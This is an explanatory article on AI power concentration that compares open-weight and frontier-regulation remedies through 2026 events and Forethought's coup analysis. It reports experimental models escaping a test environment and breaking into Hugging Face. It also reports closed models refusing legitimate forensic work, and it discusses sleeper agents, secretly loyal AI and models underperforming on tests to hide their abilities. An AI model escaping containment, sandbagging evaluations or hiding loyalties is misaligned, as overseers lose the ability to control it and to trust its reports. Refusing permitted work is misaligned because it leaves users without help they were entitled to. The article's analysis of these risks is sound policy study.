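# AI power concentration: why advocates of open weights and of safety regulation share the fear and propose opposite remedies

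## What open weights and frontier regulation are, and who argues for each

AI power concentration is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence gives a small group, perhaps a few companies or a single government, economic, political or military power that others can no longer check. Two groups warn about this and propose opposite remedies. Openness advocates want developers to publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone with suitable computers can run a copy and no company can shut others out. Safety advocates want governments to regulate the few companies that build the most capable models and to control the chips those companies need. The argument is several years old, but it took most of its current form during two weeks in July 2026.

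### July 2026

On 16 July the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (roughly the same thing as weights), and promised to publish the weights on 27 July. In blind tests by the evaluation company Arena, developers preferred it to every leading American model for one kind of programming, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

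Within days, Trump administration officials were reviving plans to steer American companies away from Chinese open models, Axios reported on 20 July in *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The year before, the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List, which would in effect cut off American access to them without a licence. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, then accused Moonshot of copying Fable, a model by the American company Anthropic, through large-scale covert distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". The administration kept defending open models throughout, Axios noted in *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The Chinese government was apparently considering its own limits on exporting Chinese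 AI technology, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*.

On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter hosted by Microsoft that urges Washington not to restrict open models. OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend, and by 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories. Anthropic did not sign. Setting out the company's position on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting a ban and asked for chip controls, action against distillation, and safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. Moonshot published K3's weights that same day, Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of AI companies asked the US government, in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", to help develop ways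 to slow frontier development deliberately. The statement had 1,324 signatories by 2 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

After the outcry from Silicon Valley, the administration backed off the restrictions, at least for a time, according to New York Times reporting that The Decoder relayed in *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. In November a White House official told Reuters that the administration's policy had long been "strong support" for open-weight models, as The Straits Times reported in *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*.

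### Weights, and what follows from publishing them

During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts a model's weights until the model produces useful outputs. The finished weights are stored in a very large file. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. A closed model stays on machines its developer controls, and customers use it through an app or a paid programming interface.

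Someone who holds a model's weights can run it privately, train it further on their own data (fine-tuning), study its inner workings and pass copies on. Anyone who downloads the weights can also retrain the model to do things the developer trained it to refuse, such as helping with hacking. Tom's Hardware reports in *Jensen Huang's five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia's next steps* that people already share versions of leading Chinese models with the refusals removed, and that security researchers have legitimate uses for them.

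The developer gives up the ability to revoke access, repair safeguards in released copies, or watch for misuse. Amodei makes this point often, and the companies' July letter concedes most of it, saying that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. By contrast, US export controls forced Anthropic's closed models Fable and Mythos offline for nearly three weeks in the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). A government could order American companies to stop using K3, but the order would not delete existing copies, which is a danger or a benefit depending on whom one expects to give the orders.

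Someone who has a model's weights still needs compute to run it, meaning chips and time on them, and a big model needs a lot. Even in a compressed format of half a byte per weight, K3 would fill about 1.4 terabytes, far beyond an ordinary laptop's memory. Three days after the launch, Moonshot itself stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, Scientific American reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. A downloaded copy also does not supply the data, staff or chips needed to train a more capable successor.

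"Open-weight" and "open-source" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, adopted a separate definition for AI in 2024. It requires developers to provide the weights, the code that trains and runs the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The terms must let anyone use, study, modify and share the system. Many open-weight models don't meet this definition. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of Meta's Llama 2, whose weights can be downloaded but whose licence departs from the open-source criteria. The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, describes Olmo, from the American research institute Ai2, as fully open so far.

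*Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) argues that even this distinction is too coarse. It divides an AI system into seven components, including compute, data, code, weights and labor, each of which can be more or less open. It also criticizes the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan for treating "open source" and "open weight" as the same. These differences matter for arguments about power because a company can release its weights while keeping its data and chips, and outsiders may need the training data as well as the weights to work out why a model behaves as it does.

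### The frontier and its regulation

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that builds such models. Whether a model qualifies can depend on what is measured. K3 tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's general text ranking. A week later, government institutes in Britain and the United States jointly tested K3's skill at cyberattack and defence and judged it significantly weaker than other frontier models. Such mixed results are a problem for anyone writing a law that applies only to "frontier models".

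Frontier regulation covers two kinds of rule. One kind binds developers, who may have to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release, let outsiders check the results, or report accidents. These requirements can vary widely, even between versions of one Massachusetts bill. The version Anthropic endorsed required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and publication of the findings, and it let the state attorney general sue companies that failed to comply. The version OpenAI endorsed weeks later had none of these provisions, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

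Other rules apply to compute. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and chips are physical goods that a government can count, track or refuse to export. Compute governance means using such controls on chips to govern AI.

American AI regulation was still limited in the summer of 2026. Several states had passed frontier safety laws, but the August federal framework relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily before releasing a model. It also stated that nothing in it should restrict open models after their release, Axios reported in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

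### Who argues for openness

The signatories of the July letter include chip makers (Nvidia, AMD and Intel), cloud providers, dozens of start-ups and the start-up fund Y Combinator. Non-profits with a long history in open software, such as Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, also signed, as did EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models.

Their reasons differ. The companies write mainly about competition, cost and American leadership. Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist and co-founder of the software company Databricks, makes a political argument. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), he grants that many leaders of frontier labs are thoughtful people, but objects that good intentions are not a system of government. Academics often have a more practical worry. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a researcher who advised the Biden White House, told Axios that losing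 access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research, since scientists can modify and study open models more freely than closed ones.

That last point divides the group, because people who want American open models to beat Chinese ones and people who want to keep using the Chinese ones can sign the same letter and then disagree about what Washington should do next. Fortune (2026) pointed out that China's leader, Xi Jinping, was using much the same pro-openness language as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, though neither Xi nor the White House is an obvious opponent of concentrated power. Not all openness advocates want closed models to disappear. Huang wrote, in a post that Noqta quoted, that the world needs both open and closed models at the frontier.

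### Who argues for regulation

Anthropic has pushed harder for regulation than any other frontier developer. It has backed state laws and proposed a federal regulator, modelled on the one for aviation, to screen advanced models before release.

Outside the companies, the safety side includes policy researchers, legislators and campaigners, who disagree about how far to go. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, has argued that open-sourcing some highly capable future models may be too risky, even though the practice has mostly done good. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, a commentary in Just Security, proposes testing every model, regardless of origin, and making market access depend on the result. In September 2026 the lead lawmakers behind three state safety laws called on the labs to coordinate and pace their work (New York State Assembly, 2026).

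Supporters of a pause go further. They want governments to halt the most advanced work altogether, because they doubt that developers will learn to align AI (make its goals reliably match human intentions) before building systems smarter than people. Not everyone who signed "Pacing the Frontier" belongs to this group. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) that they want the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

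The safety side is less united against open weights than its critics suppose. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz takes a hard line, heading a section of *AI #176 Part 2* "Open Weight Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This." But the blogger Scott Alexander, who belongs to the safety movement, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that most AI safety organisations have stayed "quietly neutral", and that he knows of none that makes the issue a centrepiece of its activism. He adds that a few have proposed policies that would make open weights impossible, but as a side effect. This is the impression of one well-connected person, who admits that he may have missed some groups.

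### People with a foot on each side

Alexander holds parts of both views. He expects that an attack will eventually push governments to ban open weights. But he also thinks openness advocates "have a point", since a downloaded model is the only kind a user can truly own, and he would rather let them try than fight them now.

Companies also appear on both sides. OpenAI, Google and Meta all signed the letter for open weights, and days later senior people at all three, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, signed the statement on pacing. These views are compatible if the models worth slowing down are different from those worth giving away. OpenAI's position is less clear than the others'. It has released an open-weight model, yet its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, described a world dominated by open weights as "a dystopian hellscape".

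CSET calls the division into two opposing camps an oversimplification, and notes that a person may favour opening today's models but oppose opening later, more dangerous ones. The forum post *Some thoughts on open-source AI (copied over from a recent twitter thread)* similarly argues that almost everyone wants great care with models that can design new weapons of mass destruction, and that people mostly disagree about how many procedures to lock in beforehand. That seems roughly right for the public debate of 2026, in which hardly anybody admitted to wanting a general ban. The terms "openness advocate" and "safety advocate" are best understood as describing the remedy a person turns to first.

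### Who stands to gain

Both sides have money at stake. Open models let many more organisations run AI on their own hardware, which raises demand for chips, as Shepard (2026) observed in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*. Nvidia, which sells the chips, also agreed in August 2026 to buy Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, according to Știrile ProTV's *De ce Trump şi JD Vance au intervenit personal*. Open models also give start-ups a cheaper component for their products. OpenAI and Anthropic earn their revenue by selling access to closed models, and a free model that is nearly as good threatens their prices just as both companies prepare to go public. The New York Times reported that both had pressed for restrictions on Chinese competitors. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accuses them of wanting the government to eliminate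 their open competition. He calls this danger regulatory capture, meaning rules that end up serving the firms they are supposed to restrain. Amodei accepts that a ban on Chinese models would shield American AI companies from competition, but says that this was never his goal.

These interests don't refute either argument. Nobody can recall published weights, whether or not the company saying so profits from closed models. A few closed providers could also hold too much power, even if Nvidia would sell more chips without them. An interest is a reason to check someone's claims, especially those that serve the interest, and to give some extra credit to claims that go against it. Nvidia and Microsoft signed a letter that concedes the loss of control after release, and Amodei agrees with its signatories that open weights strengthen competition, at least for some uses.

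## How advanced AI could place power in few hands

Power is unequal today, but many people still hold some of it. *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's profile for the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, gives a rough baseline: more than two billion people live in electoral democracies, no country takes more than a quarter of world income, and no company takes as much as 1%. Openness advocates and safety advocates both fear that AI will change this. Training costs are already rising, and customers depend on a few suppliers. Other routes to concentration require AI that can do most kinds of work, including building better AI.

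### Fewer developers

The biggest AI models cost so much to train that few organisations can afford to build them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) compares the business to a natural monopoly. Hadshar wrote the paper with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden for Forethought, a research institute that studies the arrival of advanced AI. Building a model costs an enormous sum but serving each extra customer costs very little, so a large supplier can undercut small ones. The paper cites a 2024 estimate by Cottier and colleagues that the largest training run will cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. The data centres could cost hundreds of billions. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the ranking on GPQA Diamond, a hard test of scientific knowledge.

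Governments could further reduce the number of leading AI developers. A commission of the US Congress has called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI, and a government that feared terrorists or rival states might merge the leading companies' work into one secure programme. If a project had a long lead, it could then protect that lead by buying up chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or even sabotaging them.

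High costs alone don't produce a monopoly. Universities and most start-ups can't raise a billion dollars, but many large companies and states can, and Moonshot's K3 matched the leading American models on some tests in July 2026. Hadshar also points out that developers might shift their spending from training to the computing a model uses while it answers, which more companies could afford. Rising costs are a good reason to expect few frontier developers, but a weaker reason to expect only one.

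### Dependence on a gatekeeper

An organisation that builds its work on a closed model depends on a supplier who can raise the price, change the terms or end the service. Openness advocates usually start from this problem. Hrant Kostanyan leads AI governance at Reflection, a start-up that signed the July letter. He describes the problem in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), where he compares using a closed model to renting and holding a model's weights to owning.

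His best example comes from July 2026, when experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Investigators asked leading closed models to help analyse records of the attack. The models refused because their safeguards treated the forensic work as hacking, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead. On this account, Hugging Face was refused help because it had no say over safeguards that other companies had designed with other users in mind, not because anyone had singled it out.

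Kostanyan also worries that a flaw, outage or policy change at one of a few closed labs would affect every business that had built on its models, much as one security company's faulty update crashed computers around the world in 2024.

A supplier's rules can also censor what a model discusses. Kostanyan worries about this with Chinese developers rather than American ones, because most of the leading open-weight models were Chinese by mid-2026. Even a downloaded model avoids the censored subjects until someone retrains it, which is partly why he wants other countries to build their own open models.

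For a country, dependence on a foreign company's model is also a question of self-government. A ministry or hospital can lose the model through a decision in which the country's voters had no part, as happened to users of Fable and Mythos when American export controls took those models offline. Konwinski's objection to relying on good intentions applies here too, because users cannot vote out a company that controls their access, however considerate it is.

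Kostanyan writes that three providers account for roughly 88% of the AI that American enterprises use in production through paid programming interfaces (APIs). This figure is his only evidence that the gatekeepers are few. It comes from *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, a report by Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) at the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. They surveyed 495 American decision-makers between 7 and 25 November 2025, who reported what share of their AI work ran on each model. The researchers weighted the answers by the size of each organisation's use and checked them against published financial results where they could. They estimated shares of 40% for Anthropic, 27% for OpenAI and 21% for Google.

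The figure is nearly a year old, predates K3 and leaves out consumers and every other country. Menlo discloses that it has invested in Anthropic, which comes first in its ranking. Tully and colleagues also describe the shares as spending in one sentence and as usage in another, but a supplier that charges more will have a larger share of spending than of usage.

Other data look quite different. Langfuse (2025), a company whose software helps developers monitor AI applications, put Anthropic at 7.3% and Google at 13.1% in September 2025 and concluded that the market was fragmenting. The gap is too wide to be sampling error, so the two companies must be looking at different customers or counting different things.

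Menlo's figures since 2023 can support either side. The same three providers have gained a lot as a group since 2023, when they had 69%. Menlo's earlier *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (Tully, Das and colleagues, 2025) reported 77% for them and another 9% for Meta's open-weight Llama. By the end of 2025, the share of all open models in enterprises had fallen to 11%, from 19% in 2024, and Chinese open models had 1%. But the largest supplier's share fell too, from OpenAI's 50% in 2023 to Anthropic's 40% in 2025, and customers who replace the market leader within two years are not locked in to it. The evidence supports the claim that American enterprises rely on a few suppliers, but gives less support to the claim that they cannot leave any particular one.

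### Rulers who no longer need followers

Safety advocates worry more about AI freeing rulers from their dependence on other people than about market share. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of these people can refuse, leak or strike. Forethought regards human reluctance to obey unethical or illegal orders as a crucial check on power throughout history. Machines that could do the same jobs would remove that check. *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's January 2026 essay, applies the argument to existing autocracies, which are limited by how cruel the people carrying out their repression are willing to be. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could operate an army of drones without anybody else's cooperation.

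The same reasoning applies to large projects. Hadshar notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that running Amazon takes 1.5 million. Anyone who organises work on that scale must persuade many people that it is worth doing, or at least acceptable. An organiser who used AI workers instead could do the work without persuading them.

Citizens could also lose influence over governments more gradually. Governments now have a selfish reason to keep people healthy and educated, because people produce things and pay taxes. If AI companies supplied most of the tax revenue, that reason would weaken, and politicians might listen to the companies instead, even while elections continued. Amodei agrees that democracy ultimately depends on the economy's need for the population. He thinks wealth in the US is already more concentrated than at its previous peak. John D. Rockefeller's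 fortune was about 2% of US output, which would be $600 billion today, and Elon Musk had roughly $700 billion when Amodei wrote.

Something besides economic usefulness must protect political rights, since a retired person's vote counts as much as a worker's. But every democracy so far has needed most of its adults to work, so the example of retired people doesn't show that these rights would survive without that need.

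Nobody knows whether or when AI will replace most workers. In a survey of AI researchers that Hadshar cites, respondents gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but they put the 50% date for automating all human occupations at 2116. The 69-year gap between answers to nearly identical questions is a reason not to rely on either.

### How many workers one project could run

Forethought tries to put a number on the AI workforce. By 2030, it estimates, one AI project could run the equivalent of 5 to 50 billion human workers. The calculation has two steps:

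- **Copies.** If AI systems can do a given amount of thinking with as many basic arithmetic operations as a human brain, a company could probably afford to run 1 to 10 billion copies at once.
- **Hours.** A copy can work all 8,760 hours of the year. A full-time employee works about a fifth of that, roughly 1,750 hours, so each copy counts as five workers.

Even the lower result exceeds the number of people now working worldwide. Elsewhere the paper uses the looser phrase "millions or billions" of copies, which allows for far smaller totals. The result depends heavily on the comparison with the brain, and would be lower if AI needed much more computing than a brain to do the same work.

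| Computing needed, compared with a human brain | Copies | Equivalent full-time workers |
|---|---|---|
| The same (Forethought's assumption) | 1–10 billion | 5–50 billion |
| 100 times as much | 10–100 million | 50–500 million |
| 10,000 times as much | 100,000–1 million | 500,000–5 million |

Even in the bottom row, the project has a workforce about the size of Amazon's, which very few people could control. The worry about small groups acting without human help therefore holds even if the estimate is far off. But in that case it would be much harder to defend Forethought's more dramatic claim that such a project could put far more labour into military research and hacking than the whole world does today.

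The calculation also assumes that every chip runs these workers, but a chip that is serving customers or training the next model isn't available for that. Forethought also expects AI to think much faster than people, but a copy that thinks ten times as fast uses about ten times as much computing per hour, so a project couldn't have both the full number of copies and the extra speed. Finally, the calculation assumes that each copy is at least as able as a skilled person, and a billion copies of a system that can't plan a military operation probably couldn't plan one either.

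### AI that builds better AI

A company whose AI can do AI research could use it to build a better system, then use that system to do better research. Amodei calls the danger a "runaway advantage," in which the leader keeps extending its lead and the others may never catch up.

The leading company could pull further ahead even if its rivals speed up by just as much. At the old pace, a competitor six months behind lacks six months' worth of improvements. If automated research makes both companies ten times faster and the competitor stays six months behind, it lacks what would once have taken five years to develop. The public could be even further behind, because companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, and Forethought expects them to hold back the most dangerous abilities for longer. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares a country three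 years behind in powerful AI to medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines.

One developer's chance of pulling far ahead depends on whether each round of improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find. If good ideas run out quickly, or experiments have to wait for chips, the leader slows down and the others catch up. Hadshar writes that the feedback from one improvement to the next may be too weak for any developer to get and keep a big lead.

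She also considers an extreme version in which a country or company with a monopoly on advanced AI grows until it owns nearly everything. As an illustration, a country that started with a quarter of world output and grew by 20% a year, while everyone else grew by 3%, would reach 99% of the total in about 37 years. The 20% rate is the top of the range Amodei has suggested for an economy with powerful AI. The country would have to keep the technology to itself throughout, which is hard to imagine unless it also used force or reached some resource, such as space, that others couldn't.

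### Three ways AI could help someone seize a state

Forethought connects these routes to a coup by a small group or even one person. It thinks leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to stage one, and that it could happen in an established democracy. It identifies three risk factors.

AI could place power in few hands by being openly loyal to a single leader. This could happen without a plot, because a head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, and having military robots obey him would seem natural. Forethought imagines a tense period in which an army trains its robots to follow both the law and the president, without settling which comes first. The robots might then obey him when human soldiers would have refused. Writing better instructions is difficult because laws, orders and moral norms conflict, and in a constitutional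 crisis the authorities themselves may disagree about what is legal. An army that let its robots refuse orders would also have to trust their judgement.

Another route is secret loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve the public while working for someone else. Forethought worries most about chief executives. An executive who had replaced the company's engineers with obedient AI could tell it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation could do the same to its successors, until one of them was used in the army. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. But Forethought concedes that such deception was basic and easy to discover at the time of writing, and that hiding a loyalty in a prominent model would have taken a lot of work that colleagues would probably notice. Whether that remains true depends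 on whether the person hiding the loyalty has better AI than the people looking for it.

The last way is exclusive access. If everybody had AI that could plan campaigns, design weapons and break into computers, groups could hold each other back, but a few people with much better AI than everyone else would not face that resistance. They could hack an army's autonomous weapons, or build their own in automated factories without employing anyone who might expose them. Access could be unequal within a company as well as between companies, since an executive might demand an unrestricted model for himself while his employees got a limited one. He might be able to hide its abilities by having it perform badly on tests.

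The risk factors reinforce one another. For instance, an executive with exclusive access to the best research AI could more easily plant secret loyalties in AI systems, and a secretly loyal system could give everyone else bad advice. A plotter also would not need the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the other forces from intervening.

This argument concerns technology that doesn't exist yet, and the evidence for it consists of coup history, early experiments and reasoning about incentives. Hadshar helped to write both the Forethought report and the 80,000 Hours profile, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The profile gives some reasons for doubt. People who hold power now, including voters and journalists, will resist losing it if they can see what is happening. A would-be dictator might also hesitate to rely on AI that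 could turn on him. Hadshar also points out that a few people who seized one government would still be far from making all the important decisions about the future. She expects growing wealth and interference with what the public can find out to cause much of the remaining concentration, and says experts disagree about which of these matters most.

### What Amodei says about AI companies

Amodei ranks the possible threats differently. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first, because China combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and a surveillance state. Democracies with strong AI come second, because they could use the same tools against their own citizens. Undemocratic countries that host large data centres come third, and AI companies fourth.

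He admits that it is awkward for the head of an AI company to say this. The companies run huge data centres, train the best models, know most about using them and talk to up to hundreds of millions of people, whom they could in principle "brainwash". But they lack the legitimacy and machinery of a state, so much of what a takeover requires would be illegal for them, or at least look very suspicious. He doubts that ordinary corporate governance, which exists mainly to protect shareholders, can control them. He suggests that companies could publicly promise not to stockpile weapons or let one person use large amounts of computing power without accountability.

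Amodei said in a podcast interview, reported by Fortune (2026), that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power had gathered in his industry, "almost overnight, almost by accident". He also worries, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), that with so much money at stake, powerful people will be tempted to play down the risks and keep quiet about alarming test results. In his later essay, he compares AI companies to the East India Company, which took on some of the powers of a state, and concludes that neither governments nor companies can safely be trusted with AI on their own.

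Amodei deserves some credit for these admissions, which go against his own interest. His ranking is more convenient for Anthropic. Putting China first gives American companies a reason to stay ahead and to sell AI to the armed forces of democracies, both of which he favours. Forethought, which has no models to sell, names company leaders among the most dangerous people. This doesn't directly contradict Amodei's ranking, because Forethought is asking who might stage a coup, while Amodei is also considering a country that represses its own people and conquers others.

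### Three fears that share a name

"Power concentration" can mean that a few companies dominate a market, that someone inside a country uses AI to take over the state, or that a foreign authoritarian government gets far enough ahead to dominate everyone else. People who use the phrase often mean only one of these.

Those who worry about market dominance are mostly openness advocates, particularly the start-ups and universities that buy or study models. They also extend the worry to politics, arguing that a country can't govern itself properly with AI it only rents. Forethought and Hadshar worry about a seizure of power from within. Amodei discusses both dangers along with the foreign threat, which he puts first. Many companies on the open side share that priority for commercial reasons, since they want American open models to beat Chinese ones.

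A remedy for one of these dangers may do nothing about another. Competition between five AI companies would probably keep prices down, yet all five could sell an army robots that obey the president over the law. Refusing to sell chips to China may slow the Chinese government, but it doesn't reduce the power of American companies. Government oversight makes it harder for a chief executive to seize power, but Hadshar warns that it may make it easier for an official to do so. Even a stable balance between rival countries might not help the people living in them. Amodei compares that outcome to *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which three empires cannot conquer one another but each represses its own population.

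The remedies can also work against each other. To stay ahead of China, the US government might merge the country's AI companies into one project. Forethought accepts that this could improve security and reduce the pressure to race, but it would also remove the independent developers best able to notice a hidden loyalty, and leave the army with a single supplier.

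## The openness case: spread the model weights

Openness advocates want to make model weights public so that the gatekeepers who control them have less power over AI. Their argument relies mostly on ordinary competition following the release, rather than on anyone's goodwill.

### How publishing weights weakens a gatekeeper

After a developer publishes a model's weights, any company with servers can sell access to the model. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a proposal from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, gives Amazon, Microsoft and the smaller specialists Together AI and Fireworks as examples. These hosts all offer the same model, so they compete on things like price and speed, which pushes the price towards the cost of computing. They can charge so little partly because they didn't pay to train the model.

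A customer using an open-weight model can change hosts and keep the same model. Leaving a closed model is harder, because the customer has to switch models, rewrite the instructions and repeat the tests. Customers with enough hardware can run an open-weight model themselves, and then no company or government can switch it off. Users of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos could have kept using them during the June 2026 suspension if they had held copies of the weights.

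Open weights also benefit customers who never download them, because their supplier knows that they could. Suppose a closed model is worth $100,000 a year to a business. With no alternative, the supplier could charge almost all of that. Now suppose an open model would do $80,000 worth of the same work and cost $10,000 to run. The business would gain $70,000 by using it, so the closed supplier can't charge more than $30,000 without losing the customer. If the open model were just as good as the closed one, the limit would fall to $10,000. How much the customer saves therefore depends on the quality of the open model.

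Some evidence suggests that companies do switch. American businesses are adopting Chinese open models because they work well enough and are cheaper than OpenAI's and Anthropic's products, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Airbnb runs its customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen, and the maker of the coding tool Cursor built one of its models on a version of Moonshot's Kimi.

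*Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026) cites research by Mozilla, where Raffi Krikorian is chief technology officer. The research found that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but bring in about 4% of the money. If both figures cover the same market, a given amount of work brings in roughly twelve times as much on a closed model as on an open one. Lower prices probably don't explain the whole gap, because a business that runs a model on its own machines pays for chips and electricity rather than for AI, and open models may get the simpler jobs.

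### Howard's case against licensing

The fear that safety rules could themselves concentrate power is older than the dispute of July 2026. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine learning teaching group fast.ai, gave one of its fullest statements in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He began the essay as a critical review of *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper many of whose authors had ties to OpenAI and Google. The paper proposed safety standards for the most capable models and suggested that developers might need a licence to deploy or even train them.

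Howard compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because nobody can guarantee that it will never help someone do harm. A regulator who insists on that guarantee must therefore keep the public away from the model itself and allow only a narrow, filtered service. People inside the company can still retrain the full model, study its workings and use it to build a better one. Howard argues that if AI becomes as powerful as the regulators fear, this difference in access becomes an enormous difference in power, and the rule creates the danger it was supposed to prevent.

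He then argues that large companies and governments could get around the rule by training their own models, and criminals could do so by stealing weights or bribing someone to copy them. Ambitious people would look for jobs at the labs or at the agency that grants the licences. People who couldn't afford to train a model and wouldn't steal one would be left without full access. Howard thinks the licensing agency might become the most powerful body of all, and an obvious target for regulatory capture, because it would decide who may build the most powerful technology in the world.

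Howard claims both that restrictions would leave AI in a few hands and that weights are too easy to copy for restrictions to work. These claims are in some tension. Both can be true if the copies reach only rich or ruthless people, but the more widely the weights leak, the weaker his argument about concentration becomes.

His argument about enforcement is also dated. He expected volunteers to train large models together over the internet, using the graphics chips in gaming computers, so any effective limit on computing would require surveillance of people's homes. In 2023 he put the cost of training GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, at around $100 million, which any of the world's 2,000 largest companies could have afforded. The largest training runs are now on course to cost more than a billion dollars, and the most capable open models have come from well-funded companies such as Moonshot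 rather than from volunteers. This makes limits on computing look more enforceable than he thought, but it also supports his worry that few organisations would have a full model if nobody published one.

Howard argues that if AI stops improving before it becomes extremely powerful, licensing would be unnecessary and would shelter some companies from competition, which he thinks society could live with. He thinks licensing would do the most damage if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, the future licensing was designed for, because it would hand that technology to a few organisations.

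A safety advocate would object that very powerful AI could also be catastrophic if everyone had it. Howard replies that most people are not malicious, and that a whole society using the best AI would find and counter threats better than a handful of company employees could. He compares this to the Enlightenment decision to trust ordinary people with education and the vote. The comparison supports trusting most people, but a single voter can't do much damage alone, and the safety advocate worries that a single user of advanced AI could. Much of the disagreement is about whether many well-meaning users can make up for a few dangerous ones.

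### Regulating uses instead of models

Howard wants governments to regulate what people do with AI models, because a model only calculates numbers until somebody connects it to something. Most existing law likewise punishes the person who misuses a general-purpose tool rather than its maker. He would add safety checks for high-risk uses such as medicine and require organisations to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. Governments could also protect the equipment an attacker would need. He admits that securing every benchtop DNA printer would be a big job, but argues that it would be smaller and less intrusive than restricting the world's computers.

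Howard goes too far when he concludes that developing a model can't be harmful in itself. OpenAI was still testing its experimental models, and no customer was using them, when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Howard could answer that running a test is also a use, but then rules about uses would have to apply inside the labs, before release. Liability also deters only people a court can identify and punish, and someone who runs a downloaded model in private may be hard to find.

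AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) develops the same approach but looks more closely at how harm happens. An attacker usually has to get past others besides the model's developer. A bank can block a suspicious payment, a software company can fix the flaw a hacker wants to exploit, and a supplier of synthetic DNA can refuse an order. The article therefore proposes allowing powerful open models by default and restricting one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that nobody can reduce by less burdensome means. It also calls for good evidence of that risk, because governments don't restrict electricity or the web over speculative harms.

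Part of that evidence is now out of date. In August 2025, AI Frontiers claimed that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. The break-in at Hugging Face came eleven months later, so that may no longer be true, at least for hacking. The article's proposed rules are less dated. If necessary, it would require frontier developers to get an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with government testing institutes and document why they decided to publish. These rules would give governments early warning of a dangerous model without banning open release.

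### What the July letter adds

The companies behind the July 2026 letter hosted by Microsoft make a more commercial argument. They want competition to keep the gains of AI from being "concentrated in a few hands". They argue that if many organisations can adapt and run advanced models, developers will face more rivals, as will the companies that sell chips, cloud services and applications. Customers also get more control, because they can keep their data to themselves, test a model against their own needs, and change supplier without losing the specialised abilities they have built up.

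The signatories also share Kostanyan's worry about relying on a few closed models, which they call single points of failure. They argue that such a model can be breached or go wrong in ways outsiders can't detect, and that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'.

Publishing weights solves only part of this problem. A business with its own copy no longer depends on one supplier. But if thousands of businesses run the same open model, they share its flaws, and no central supplier can repair every copy. Using several different models protects against a shared flaw, whether or not they are open.

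The letter asks policymakers to help start-ups and researchers with computing, to support shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid premature restrictions on open models as a way of "keeping the frontier plural". But a frontier with several developers is plural even if none of them releases an open model. The letter doesn't commit any signatory to publishing its best model. The companies even recommend saving frontier models for the hardest problems and using cheaper, specialised ones for everything else. OpenAI and Google could agree to all of this without changing what they sell.

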